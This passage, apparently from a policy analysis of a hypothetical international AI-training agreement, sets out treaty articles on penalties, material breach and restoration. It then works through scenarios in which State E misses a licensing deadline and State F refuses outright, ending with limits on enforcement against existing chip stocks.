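> (4) *Penalties.* A Party that refuses to act, or misses two agreed steps without good reason, shall lose its vote and all imports of advanced AI chips from other Parties after 60 days' notice.
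>
> (5) *Material breach.* If the Party still lacks a required law 12 months after the penalties begin, it commits a material breach. The other Parties may then suspend its remaining benefits under this Agreement by a three-quarters vote.
>
> (6) *Continuing duties.* No measure under this Article suspends any Party's duty to report, accept inspection, or license or stop training.
>
> (7) *Restoration.* All measures shall end within 14 days after the Party has the required law and passes a readiness test. A draft law is not enough.
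>
> (8) *Force.* This Article does not authorise the use of force.

Suppose the agreement entered into force on 1 January 2029, so most licensing laws are due by 1 January 2031. State E, which has one data centre with 3,000 chips, misses the deadline because an election has delayed its bill. The Technical Body finds on 31 January that State E lacks capacity. Drafters and money have to arrive by 1 April, and State E has until 31 January 2032 to finish. It keeps its vote but can't import chips to expand the data centre. The existing chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 14 weeks, so State E's power to suspend training still matters. Comoros avoided a CITES suspension by submitting a draft law and a timetable, then stopped communicating. If State E did the same, it would soon miss two agreed steps and face the penalties.

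State F has 100,000 chips. Its minister announces that the country will never license AI training, and it rejects all help. The Technical Body finds on 31 January that this is a refusal and gives notice the same day, so State F loses its vote and its chip imports on 1 April. The other parties could also argue that the announcement was a repudiation, in which case the extra year in paragraph 5 would not apply to them.

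None of this would stop State F from using the chips it has. The penalties would hurt more as those chips aged, unless State F could make its own. If a company there began a covered run after a determination, the other parties could bring a claim or take countermeasures, but probably not before the run had finished. Some of those parties would want to leave the agreement, and their AI companies would encourage them to. Paragraph 6 would at least prevent them from treating State F's refusal as permission for unlicensed training at home.
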